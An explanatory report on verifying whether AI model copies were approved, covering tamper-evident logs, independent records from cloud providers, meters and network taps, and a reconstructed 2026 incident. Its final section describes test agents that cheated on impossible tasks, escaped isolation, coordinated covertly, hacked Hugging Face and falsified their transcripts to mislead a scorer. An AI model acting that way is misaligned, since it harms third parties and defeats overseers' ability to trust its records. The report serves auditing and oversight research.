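She needs three hashes from the company and doesn't have to see the other seven entries. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A proof for a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

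For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's program produced a proof of about 3 KB, while a hash chain might require 800 MB. The program could add 1,750 events per second on one processor core of the time, so the storage and processing needed should be small for a company that starts a few thousand copies a day.

The scheme also allows for companies that have to delete old entries. A company and its auditors agree in advance which entries it may delete, and the company can later prove that it deleted no others. Without such a scheme, a company that deleted old entries to save space might be unable to show that it had not also removed one that reflected badly on it.

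In a log with a single entry, the entry's hash is the root, so a correct inclusion proof contains no other hashes. Schrock requires checking software to reject an empty proof for any larger log. Otherwise a forger could present the hash of a false entry as the root of a log with a million entries, and the check would succeed.

### Checkpoints and consistency proofs

An inclusion proof is reliable only if the root that the investigator checks it against is reliable. If the company sends her both the proof and the root, it could have rewritten the log and computed a new root first. Somebody outside the company therefore has to hold an earlier root. Companies can provide that root in a checkpoint, a short signed statement of the log's root and number of entries.

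Suppose a regulator receives a checkpoint from East-2 every midnight. Each new root differs from the last because the log has grown, so the regulator uses a consistency proof to check that the company has only added entries.

In an example from Crosby and Wallach, the old checkpoint covers three entries and the new one covers seven. The company sends five hashes: the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, the separate hashes of entries 3 and 4, the joint hash of entries 5 and 6, and the hash of entry 7. The regulator's software computes the old root from the first two hashes, which cover entries 1 to 3, and the new root from all five. If both roots match the checkpoints, the first three entries have not changed. To alter entry 2 between the checkpoints and still match both roots, the company would need two different texts with the same hash, which nobody knows how to find.

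So if the engineer edited the entry for copy 41 on 20 May, the company could not prove that its new log was consistent with the checkpoint from the night of 8 May. The regulator would know that something had changed, but not what. To find out, it could ask for an inclusion proof, against the checkpoint's root, for every entry made by 8 May. The company could not supply one for the altered entry. If the company said it had lost the whole log, the regulator could tell from the checkpoint how many entries were missing, but nobody could reconstruct them from a 32-byte root.

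The engineer could still make the change at 20:00 on 8 May, four hours before the regulator received the day's checkpoint. That checkpoint would then cover the false entry, and a corrected entry would not match it. Hourly checkpoints would leave at most an hour for such a change, and they are so small that there is little reason to send them less often. Somebody also has to check them. Crosby and Wallach note that a company can change the entries a checkpoint covers without being discovered if it knows nobody will audit that checkpoint.

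### Logs that show different versions to different readers

A company with two outside readers could keep two logs. Suppose a hosting firm bills the company for every start, so the company has to show it all 43 starts, but shows the regulator a version with 40. Each version has its own root, so every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds as long as each reader checks only the version it received.

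Readers can compare checkpoints to detect whether the company has shown them different versions of the log. If two checkpoints cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the company has signed two incompatible histories. If the numbers of entries differ, the readers can demand a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, which the company can't produce if the versions conflict.

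Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers pass on the checkpoints they receive, or that the log's keeper publishes them where everyone sees the same ones. Schrock recommends that independent parties countersign each checkpoint. An EMILIA receipt includes its own checkpoint, but Schrock acknowledges that this can't reveal a second version of the log.

If a regulator is the log's only reader, it has nobody to compare checkpoints with. The company could then leave three starts out of the log from the outset and never need a second version. Comparing checkpoints can't show whether the log was complete to begin with.

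### From website certificates to SCITT

Certificate Transparency applied these ideas to the certificates that browsers use to recognize genuine websites. Nordberg (2014) told a cryptography mailing list in *Auditable logs?* that it relies on the kind of Merkle trees Crosby and Wallach describe. The companies that issue certificates submit them to logs, which return signed timestamps, and auditors check the logs. An issuer can still make a false certificate, but doing so leaves evidence in a log that the issuer can't edit without being detected.

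*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends the method to signed statements of almost any kind. The IETF has approved this architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), as a Proposed Standard, so it has a much firmer status than the individual drafts by Schrock, Nelson and Dalugoda. Its examples of suitable statements include "release approvals" and "deployment records", which are close to what a rule on AI copies would need.

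The company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, the organization that keeps the log. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, a set of conditions it must publish in the same log. It then adds the statement and returns a receipt, which contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. A company can register one statement with several services, so no single service has to be trustworthy.

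An AI company that doesn't want outsiders to read its approvals can register a hash of each one and keep the text private. Readers of the log might still learn something from the order and timing of the entries, such as when the company was preparing a release.

Birkholz and colleagues concede that registration proves only who made a statement, and that the statement may be false. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. They advise rejecting any statement that has no receipt from a trusted service. This would work well for approvals, because the company needs them to be accepted and so has a reason to register them. It would work badly for records of copies being started, because a company that had exceeded its limit would have a reason to leave some unregistered.

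### Proving that the approval came first

A receipt from an outside service also provides independent evidence of time, which the approver's signature does not. The registration time is when the service added the signed record to its log, according to the service's clock. Suppose the approver signs the record for 40 copies at 16:03 on 5 May and the company registers it two minutes later. The receipt shows that the signed record existed by 16:05, almost 17 hours before the copies were due to start.

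A timestamp of this kind shows only the latest time at which a record could have been made. That is enough for the approval, because it does no harm if she signed earlier, but not for the copies. If the company registers a start at 09:02 on 6 May, the receipt shows that the company had recorded the start by then, but the copy could have been running since 4 May.

To set an earliest possible time, the start order and the log entry should include the hash of the approval's receipt. Nobody could have known that hash before the service issued the receipt, so the entry must be later than 16:05 on 5 May. The machine's hardware could also sign the hash at start-up as part of its attestation, which would give the investigator evidence about the copy itself as well as the records.

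The receipt would also have shown that the administrator backdated an approval for 43 copies. The earliest receipt he could have gotten for that record would be dated 20 May, two weeks after the copies started. To issue an earlier receipt, the service would have to insert the record into a part of its log for which other people already hold checkpoints, and it could not then produce a consistency proof.

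A late receipt doesn't prove fraud. The network may have failed, or somebody may have forgotten to register a genuine approval. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that statements may not appear in the log in the order their issuers signed them. A regulator could avoid most disputes over late receipts by ruling that an approval takes effect only when an outside service registers it.

If only hashes are registered, a dishonest company could prepare signed approvals for 40, 60 and 100 copies on 5 May, register all three hashes, and later show the investigator whichever approval matched the number of copies it had made. She should therefore ask for the document behind every hash the company registered that week. SCITT would make the search easier because each statement has to include a name for its subject, although the company chooses the name.

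Schrock also wants an independent authority to supply the time if a reader needs it. The text that the approver signs can also include the hash of the log's most recent receipt. This might expose a careless forger who dates an approval 5 May but includes the hash of a receipt from 19 May.

### What the *Auditable Agents* figures show

Nian and colleagues argue that agents need records from which an outsider can reconstruct their actions. They support this with results from three tools that members of the group built. They acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the case and that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

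One of the tools, Aegis, intercepts an agent's request to use a tool, scans it for signs of an attack, applies the operator's rules, and then allows the request, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It also produces a signed, hash-chained record. The median delay over 1,000 consecutive requests was 8.3 milliseconds, which addresses the objection that checking and recording every action would slow agents down too much. In a separate test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the testers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless requests.

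The 8.3 milliseconds may not include signing the record, because the listed parts of the delay are only extracting the request, sending it over the network, classifying it and applying the rules. The figure also doesn't measure how long a person takes to approve a request, or whether an outsider would notice if the operator rewrote the records. Speed would matter little for AI copies anyway, because downloading a large model takes far longer. More seriously, Aegis records which agent acted but not the full chain of delegation behind it, so the record of an agent's request for a copy might not lead back to the approver.

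The second tool, Agent Audit, scans program code for security weaknesses. It reported 617 findings in six well-known open-source agent projects and classified 269 as critical. About 64 percent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure log quality or cover any commercial systems.

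Some of the 617 findings may also be false alarms. When the group scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting marked 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those reflected deliberate design choices in OpenClaw, so the share may be different for the six projects. The group's review of earlier work is more direct evidence of a shortage, because only two of the approaches it examined protected their records against undetected changes.

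The third tool tries to recover who wrote what when the logs are missing. As each agent writes, the tool uses a secret key to slightly bias the agent's choice of words. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82 to 87 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words). In a harder test, with all the agents' names removed, agent-level attribution fell to between 21 and 24 percent, compared with at most about 4 percent for the other methods.

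An investigator might use this method to learn which agent wrote an order to start more copies, if the order survived and the company had set up the keys beforehand. An unapproved copy running without the tool would leave no such pattern. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't check compliance with a rule or repair an altered log. They accept that no later analysis can recover a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere. For example, if the start entries never included the approval record's hash, an investigator couldn't recover it from the wording of the agents' messages.

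## How can an investigator find copies that were never recorded?

An investigator can see when a log entry lacks a field, because the rest of the entry is still there. But a copy that nobody recorded leaves no visible gap in the log. The sequence numbers are unbroken because the software never numbered the copy's start, and every hash and signature still verifies, so the log passes integrity checks even though it is incomplete.

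Financial auditors have long treated occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the books include every event) as separate questions, and one of their international standards distinguishes the two. To test completeness, an auditor starts with evidence from outside the books, such as a customer's confirmation of an order, and looks for the matching entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts this practice to AI agents, whose actions often leave no trace except a log written by the agent's own software.

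### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao calls a claim auditable if somebody has fixed four things before anyone reaches a verdict, and if the investigator can actually obtain the records. The statement "every copy was approved" fixes none of them. Suppose that the company rents the machines in East-2 from a cloud provider and uses one machine for each copy. A checkable version of its claim might look like this:

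| Element | Entry for the 40 copies |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Deployment policy, version 12: every start needs a grant that the authorization server issued beforehand under the head of deployment's signed record |
| Actions and period | Every start of a copy on the machines rented for East-2, from 09:00 on 6 May to 09:00 on 9 May |
| Records and their writers | Machine starts and stops (the cloud provider); grants (the authorization server); weights hashes (the company's log and the machines' hardware); the signed approval (the approver, with a receipt from an outside service) |
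| Decision rule | Supported, contradicted or undecidable, as defined below |

This version covers much less than the original. The company could truthfully call it supported while running a hundred copies at another provider, so anyone who hasn't read the scope would learn little from a verdict.

Under Zhao's decision rule, a claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if every action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the investigator must name the record that would have settled it.

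A single bad start contradicts the claim, so supporting it requires an account of every start, including any the company would prefer to hide.

### Why the same records cannot support two histories

Zhao's main proof compares two possible histories of 7 May. In the first, the company starts copies A and B, each with a grant. In the second, it also starts copy C without a grant and leaves C out of its log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the log is identical in both.

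An investigator who has only that log must reach the same verdict in both histories. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, a method that never returns a false verdict must return "undecidable".

The result also holds whenever one more unapproved start would leave every independent record unchanged. No reliable method can then support the claim, even if the company has been honest. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't help, because they cover only what the company chose to record.

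A similar proof applies to approvals. If only the company recorded an approval, or if the independent record omits a detail the policy requires, such as the weights hash, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved that copy, so they can't prove that it was approved.

These proofs rest on a simplified model:

- The audited party may leave out an action, but never records one that it didn't take.
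- An independent writer records accurately what passes through it, and the audited party can't alter its records.
- An approval that an independent writer records for a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

The first assumption is doubtful for copies. A company has little reason to invent a start, but it might well invent a stop, which would make 41 running copies look like 40. The third assumption fails whenever colleagues share a PIN. Relaxing these two assumptions makes "supported" even harder to reach, because more histories then fit the same records. It weakens "contradicted" more, because that finding depends on the recorded action having really happened.

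Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, and accepts an authorization server run by another team as an independent writer. That is reasonable for a firm checking its own email agent, but a regulator who suspects the whole company can't treat the server as independent, because both teams have the same employer. The regulator can still use the grant log as evidence against the company, which is unlikely to have deleted a grant that protected it. For a grant to count in the company's favor, it needs outside evidence, such as a dated receipt from a transparency service.

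Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent emails documents, and has not tested it on real cases. The proofs don't depend on such a test, but one could show how often investigators who follow the method reach the right verdict.

### The *Hearsay* experiments

The best evidence that a second writer helps in practice comes from coding agents. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and also records what happened. None of the sixteen agent frameworks it examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that could only be added to, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen had no such log.

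A language model made these judgments by reading the source code, and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no checkable record. Human reviewers checked a sample of the group's other judgments about the frameworks, but not these.

Dai and colleagues then made one harness, aider, write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. They had added a hash chain to aider's record, and the chain verified in all 28 runs. Zhao's proof predicts this result for the omissions. The fabrications passed because a hash chain protects whatever the software writes, whether or not it is true.

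Some gaps appeared without any interference. Another harness, SWE-agent, rejected replies that contained several tool calls and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 records in one set of runs lacked calls that the model had made. An investigator who finds an unrecorded copy should probably consider a design flaw like this before suspecting concealment.

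Careful reading was a poor substitute for comparing a record with a second one. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, the most reliable of three language models flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by vote, caught 37 percent of the altered records.

To fix this, the group kept a ledger using a separate process that the harness couldn't control. The ledger logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every program the agent started, and every file it changed. A script then compared the ledger with the record. It counted anything found only in the ledger as an omission from the record, and anything found only in the record as a fabricated or changed entry.

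In the most careful test, the group fixed the comparison rules before making 84 new runs with a third company's model. The script found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on the 84 clean records. (It did report missing material in 15 of the clean records, but those were SWE-agent's real omissions.)

An earlier test shows why the rules should be set before anyone reads the records. A harness legitimately writes some text of its own, so the script needs a list of text to exempt. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the script flagged 37 of 115 clean records. After the group read the records and extended the list, the script flagged one. A company comparing its own log with a provider's will also be tempted to explain away mismatches after seeing them.

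Dai and colleagues also considered the possibility of a falsified ledger. The model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. In another experiment, a harness changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false results. In all 11 runs where tests had failed, the log of programs still showed the failures.

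These results come from five harnesses on tasks of at most seven minutes, and none of the tests involved counting copies of a model. In the 84 runs, the group confined each agent to a network whose only exit was the logging program. An investigator looking for an unapproved copy can't assume this confinement, since the copy she most wants to find may have left the network. She can still use the two-way comparison and the idea of placing the second writer at a point the activity can't avoid.

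### Who could be the second writer for copies?

A copy needs chips and electricity to run, and its weights have to reach the machine. Other parties supply or observe most of these things, and each of those parties could keep a record.

| Possible second writer | What it sees | What it misses | Its tie to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Machines rented, hours billed | Which model runs, and how many copies share a machine | The developer is a customer, sometimes a very large one |
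| Cluster scheduler | Each start and stop that it orders | Copies started by hand | The developer usually runs it |
| Chip hardware | Software loaded in a protected area | Copies that start outside that area | The developer often controls the machine; the chipmaker sells to it |
| Electricity meter | Power used by each server | What the power was for | Depends on who installs and guards the meter |
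| Network tap | Data entering and leaving the building | Work that stays inside | The developer and the inspector can both watch it |

**Cloud providers.** *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, surveyed the records cloud providers already keep. For billing, providers record the hardware each customer requested and the hours of use, which the customer would find difficult or impossible to alter. Many also monitor power and network traffic to keep the service running. But a provider can't currently tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data.

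An investigator can count copies from a provider's bill only if the customer's rentals correspond to copies in a known way. If the company rents one machine per copy, for example, 43 machine starts correspond to 43 copies. But the bill would show only one long rental if the company rented a block of machines for a year and started copies on them as it liked.

Providers also have commercial reasons not to examine their customers too closely. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic and rent it computing capacity. A falsified bill would still be risky for a provider, because its accountants and tax authorities rely on the same figures. A developer that owns its data centers is its own provider, so no outside party keeps a second record unless a regulator arranges for one.

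Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an auditor could check a provider's figures. The provider would add up the computing it allocated to each customer and compare the total with the hours billed. Readings of chip use and power would support the comparison. A customer could evade this check by spreading its work over several providers, so they suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They concede that most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the owner of the chips.

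The scheduler, the software that controls the cluster, has by far the most detailed record because it starts each copy. But the developer normally controls the scheduler, so its log isn't independent of the developer's other records. It is independent only if the cloud provider runs the scheduler as a service and the developer can't edit the log.

**Meters and chip-hours.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests putting an electricity meter on each server's power supply and protecting it with seals and cameras. The readings would be used to estimate chip-hours, the number of chips in use multiplied by the time they run. An investigator can then add up all the declared and verified work and check whether the remaining capacity is large enough for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting.

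Suppose each of the 40 copies uses eight chips for the full 72 hours, for a total of 40 × 8 × 72 = 23,040 chip-hours. A forty-first copy running the whole time would add 576 chip-hours, or 2.5 percent, which an investigator with good meters might detect. A copy that ran for one hour would add only eight chip-hours, about 0.03 percent, which would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

The accounts may also fail to balance for innocent reasons. Chips sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, so a company could honestly declare 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a training run in which its chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If a company's chips work more efficiently than the investigator assumes, it has spare capacity that she doesn't count. Compute accounting was designed to find large training runs, which use far more chips than a few extra copies.

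Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one AI chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned how the current behaved during the two permitted activities, answering requests and standing idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

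The probe would probably treat an unapproved copy answering requests as permitted, because it does the same kind of work as an approved one. The probe would be more useful on chips that the company has declared idle, where any running copy should change the current, though Kimpson did not test a reference made only from recordings of idle chips.

The method also depends on recordings that show all of the permitted work and nothing else. If a type of work is missing, the program usually raises constant alarms, which the inspector notices. But adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the program miss one form of hidden training completely, with no extra alarms to warn the inspector.

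**Network taps.** To run a copy of a secret model elsewhere, someone must move its weights out of the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that hashes all data entering and leaving a data center. The inspector receives only the hashes. She later picks some at random, and the company must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Simple optical splitters let the inspector and the company monitor each other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

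By their calculation, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching a company that had misreported 0.1 percent of its records. A single theft of weights could involve a much smaller share of the records. If all records were the same size and 140 GB of weights left among a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of other traffic, the same number of checks would have about a 36 percent chance of finding any of them. Adding up the data sent to each address might reveal the transfer sooner, unless the thief divided it among many addresses.

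The device is only a design so far. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, and doesn't directly prevent the work. A forty-first copy inside would draw attention only if it communicated with the outside.

### Receipts from the party that receives the request

Bills arrive weeks after the activity they cover and are written for another purpose. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) instead proposes that any service that receives a request from an AI agent should sign a receipt for it with the service's own key. The agent and its operator never hold that key, so they can't forge the receipt. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. In Figuera's tests, making a receipt took about half a millisecond of computing time.

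For copies, the cloud provider would be the receiving party. Each time it accepted an order to start a machine, it would sign a receipt with the time, the type of request, the result and hashes of the details. The order should include the hash of the approval record, so that the receipt is evidence that the provider received that hash.

Some of the design would have to change, however. Figuera's design is meant to protect an agent's owner from a dishonest operator. In the example, the AI company is both owner and operator, and only it could decrypt the receipts, so the provider would need to encrypt a second copy for the regulator. Receipts are also filed under a hash of the authorization token used, so the investigator could find receipts only for tokens she already knew about. An unapproved start might have used a different token.

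A set of valid receipts may also be incomplete. If a log holds twenty matching receipts and its operator returns ten, all ten pass every check. The investigator can download the whole log and search it herself, or the provider can file each receipt in several logs so that no single operator can hide it. Neither measure helps if the copy started without a request to a participating service. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and doesn't solve it.

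Services also have little reason to issue receipts voluntarily, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A rule on AI copies could give providers a reason by requiring developers to rent only from those that issue receipts. That would be simpler than persuading every service on the internet, because a few companies rent out most of the large clusters.

### Reconciling the 43 starts

The investigator now has the provider's record for East-2, which shows 43 machine starts. She compares it with the company's deployment log. Each machine start has a log entry, and each entry has a machine start, so the company has not left out any start that the provider recorded. She then looks for a grant for each start. In this version of the example, the authorization server's grants expire after 15 minutes.

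| Starts | What the records show | Verdict on these starts |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | A grant issued before the start; weights, place and period match the approval | Comply |
| 2 | Restarts, each with a grant naming the failed copy; the provider had already switched off the old machine | Comply |
| 2 | At 22:10 and 22:12 on 7 May; no grant in a grant log that is complete for that evening | Break the policy |
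| 1 | At 03:20 on 7 May; the grant log from 03:00 to 04:00 is lost | Undecidable |

Either of the two evening starts is enough to contradict the claim as a whole, and finding the lost hour's log would not change that. Without those two starts, the claim would have been undecidable, because the grant for the 03:20 start is missing from the surviving records but may have existed. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to report the 03:20 start as a violation. The investigator should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

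The investigator can count the two evening starts as violations only because they appear in both the provider's records and the company's own log. The provider's records show that two machines started, but not what they ran. The company's log shows that they loaded the customer support model, and a company has no reason to invent an unapproved start. If the log had omitted the starts, the investigator would have known only that two rented machines had run something.

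She also has to be sure that the grant log is complete for the period when a missing grant could have been issued. Because grants last 15 minutes, a grant for the 22:10 start must date from 21:55 or later, long after the lost hour of 03:00 to 04:00. If grants had lasted a day, the server could have issued both missing grants during that hour. She then could not have decided those two starts either, or the claim as a whole. A gap in the log is therefore less harmful when grants are short-lived.

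Even an unaltered grant log may be incomplete, because the server may have issued a grant without logging it. Before choosing "contradicted", the investigator should ask the company for the two tokens, because a genuine token with the server's signature could prove that a grant existed. Outside checkpoints of the grant log may also help with the lost hour. If they show that the server logged one entry during that hour, the entry may well have been the missing grant, but it could also have been a refusal.

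The company has a fairly good reply. The provider's record shows that the copy from 03:20 had stopped before the evening, so only 38 copies were running when the other two started. The total never passed the 40 that the head of deployment had approved. On this view, the two starts were within her approval, and the only fault was that somebody bypassed the permission system.

The policy determines whether that reply succeeds. Version 12 requires a grant for every start, so the two starts broke it. A policy that only limited the number, model, place and period would have allowed them, and they would not have contradicted the claim. The policy therefore has to be settled before the results are known, or the company could choose the more convenient reading afterward.

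The verdict also doesn't show who started the two copies. It might have been an engineer, someone who stole her password, or a model using her account. Zhao describes a similar problem with an email sent from a shared account, where the claim covered only emails the agent had sent. The company's claim avoids this problem because it covers every copy started on the rented machines, whoever started it.

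### Copies outside every writer's view

Most of the possible second writers would miss a copy on a server rented under a false name in another country. The provider of East-2 would have no machine to bill, and the meters and probes would be on other hardware. A network tap might have recorded the weights leaving, but not if the thief took them before the tap was installed. It also would not help with a model that anyone can download.

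The foreign server's owner would have a billing record, but the investigator would have to know which owner to ask. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, customers can falsify much of the identifying information that providers collect. A single copy of a small model also needs so little computing that it could pass as an ordinary customer's work. Avellar and Grunewald would audit only customers above a certain level of use, which is sensible for export controls but would miss such a copy.

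Privately owned hardware may leave no bill, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared hardware from their design. Physical inspections can also miss such hardware. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas, complete with serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

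Zhao's proof applies directly to these cases. Whatever records the investigator collects, they would be the same if one more copy had run on a machine that none of the records' writers could observe. She can therefore never support the claim that no unapproved copy ran anywhere. She could disprove it by finding one, perhaps because the owner of a hacked computer noticed that it had become slow and asked someone to look at it.

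## What could investigators establish after the 2026 agent incidents?

In the best-documented case of 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face noticed that its computers had been hacked and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. By 20 July, OpenAI had evidence that its own AI agents had carried out the attack.

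The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of tests that measures how well a model can attack software. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet, exchanged messages, and attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

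### How OpenAI connected the attack to its agents

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI writes that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had disabled a shared store of software packages, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights there. The responders took the store offline, and testing resumed on 7 July. The incident response leads did not yet know that the agents had used the store as a message board, although it contained the messages.

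The agents compromised Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI took at least a week to link them to the breach. An alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and the next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matches were strong evidence because each company had kept its records independently, as a second writer should.

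Hugging Face also recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's reconstruction described the attacker as "an agent", but METR later counted about 700 agents. Hundreds of agents that share stolen passwords and connections can probably look like one intruder to the victim, so only the developer's records could show how many there were.

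### Which records existed and who wrote them

| Record | Writer | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning | OpenAI's testing software | About 1,300 examined | Gaps, and some entries that agents had falsified |
| Message board | The agents | 1.2 million entries, forming over 70,000 messages and files | Any agent could post under any name |
| Security alerts and server records | OpenAI's monitoring tools and servers | Not published | METR could not search them directly |
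| Record of the intrusion | Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions | Does not separate the agents |

### How METR counted 1,200 agents and 700 participants

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators first had to find the ones that had used the message board. Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. Their first sets contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack.

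On the second visit, the investigators tested whether those transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent. OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI also repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. Most of the agents' activity was therefore missing from the transcripts, and a report based on them could have left out important events.

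For the third visit, OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location. The search found 1,196 transcripts, of which 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The figure of roughly 1,200 agents seems to come from this search. When METR repeated the tracing test, it matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the larger set, and for 93 it found the exact action that posted the message. METR concluded that agents in this set had written "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. This is slightly too strong, since one failure in 100 is also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5 percent.

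METR counted roughly 700 agents by having GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript for attacks on Hugging Face or work that clearly supported them, such as looking for exposed passwords. Counting only the agents that ran commands on Hugging Face's machines would presumably have given a smaller number.

Both figures count agents, so an investigator enforcing a limit of 40 copies could not tell from them how many copies had been running.

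The tracing test also could not reveal an agent that never posted on the main board. METR found that agents communicated elsewhere too, though probably much less. Both the search and the test could have missed an agent that joined the attack without using the board.

### What METR could not settle

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, listed a different command from the one that had run. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and were testing ways to mislead it. METR saw only small, obvious attempts but could not rule out better forgeries. A hash chain would not have exposed any of the forgeries.

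Other activity was missing. When a machine was reset, the agent's recent history disappeared from the transcript. METR estimates that this removed 3 to 4 percent of the activity. One agent remarked that it did not remember sending some of its own messages. Some transcripts also ended too early. In one case, a program an agent had started was still posting messages about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. METR thinks the agent was probably still running, but it may have stopped and left the program running.

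The message board may not have been intact either. Agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held it by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy it until 20 July. METR considers it unlikely that the agents changed or deleted much. If someone had kept a checkpoint from 13 July outside those machines, the investigators could have used it to check for changes.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds. The largest was about nine hours, which could reverse the apparent order of an approval and the start of a copy.

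METR also does not know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped together at about 01:30 on 12 July. It suspects that an outside process killed them. Investigators could probably have found the reason immediately in a deployment log that recorded why each agent stopped.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read everything themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it once missed a large amount of data. It was also one of the two models under investigation, and METR admits that deliberate deception might have gone undetected. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what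 the report notes.

### Permission to run and permission to act

METR writes that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments" on 7 July and that its researchers then began launching the tests. This is the closest thing to an approval record in the published accounts, but it does not name an approver. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions for the investigation, and none was about who had authorized the runs.

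For most of the 1,200 agents, an investigator with the transcripts could establish which model ran, roughly when, and on what task. OpenAI's internal records may well identify the researcher who launched each batch and the person who allowed testing to resume. The published evidence is not enough to determine whether a named person approved each agent, though nobody has suggested that any agent lacked such approval.

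The evidence of what the agents were allowed to do is much better. Their instructions were to attack a test program through one specified weakness. Attacking another company was plainly outside that permission, and METR found that agents recognized this in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents therefore had permission to run but not to carry out the attack. If the only rule had been that a human must approve each copy, investigators might have found no violation.

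Access records can obscure this difference. OpenAI had given the agents a shared password for the package store so that they could install software, and in May the agents used it to exchange messages without exploiting any flaw. Their requests would have looked permitted in the store's access records. Blycha and colleagues argue more generally that current protocols can establish an agent's technical authorization but not the legal authority under which it acted.

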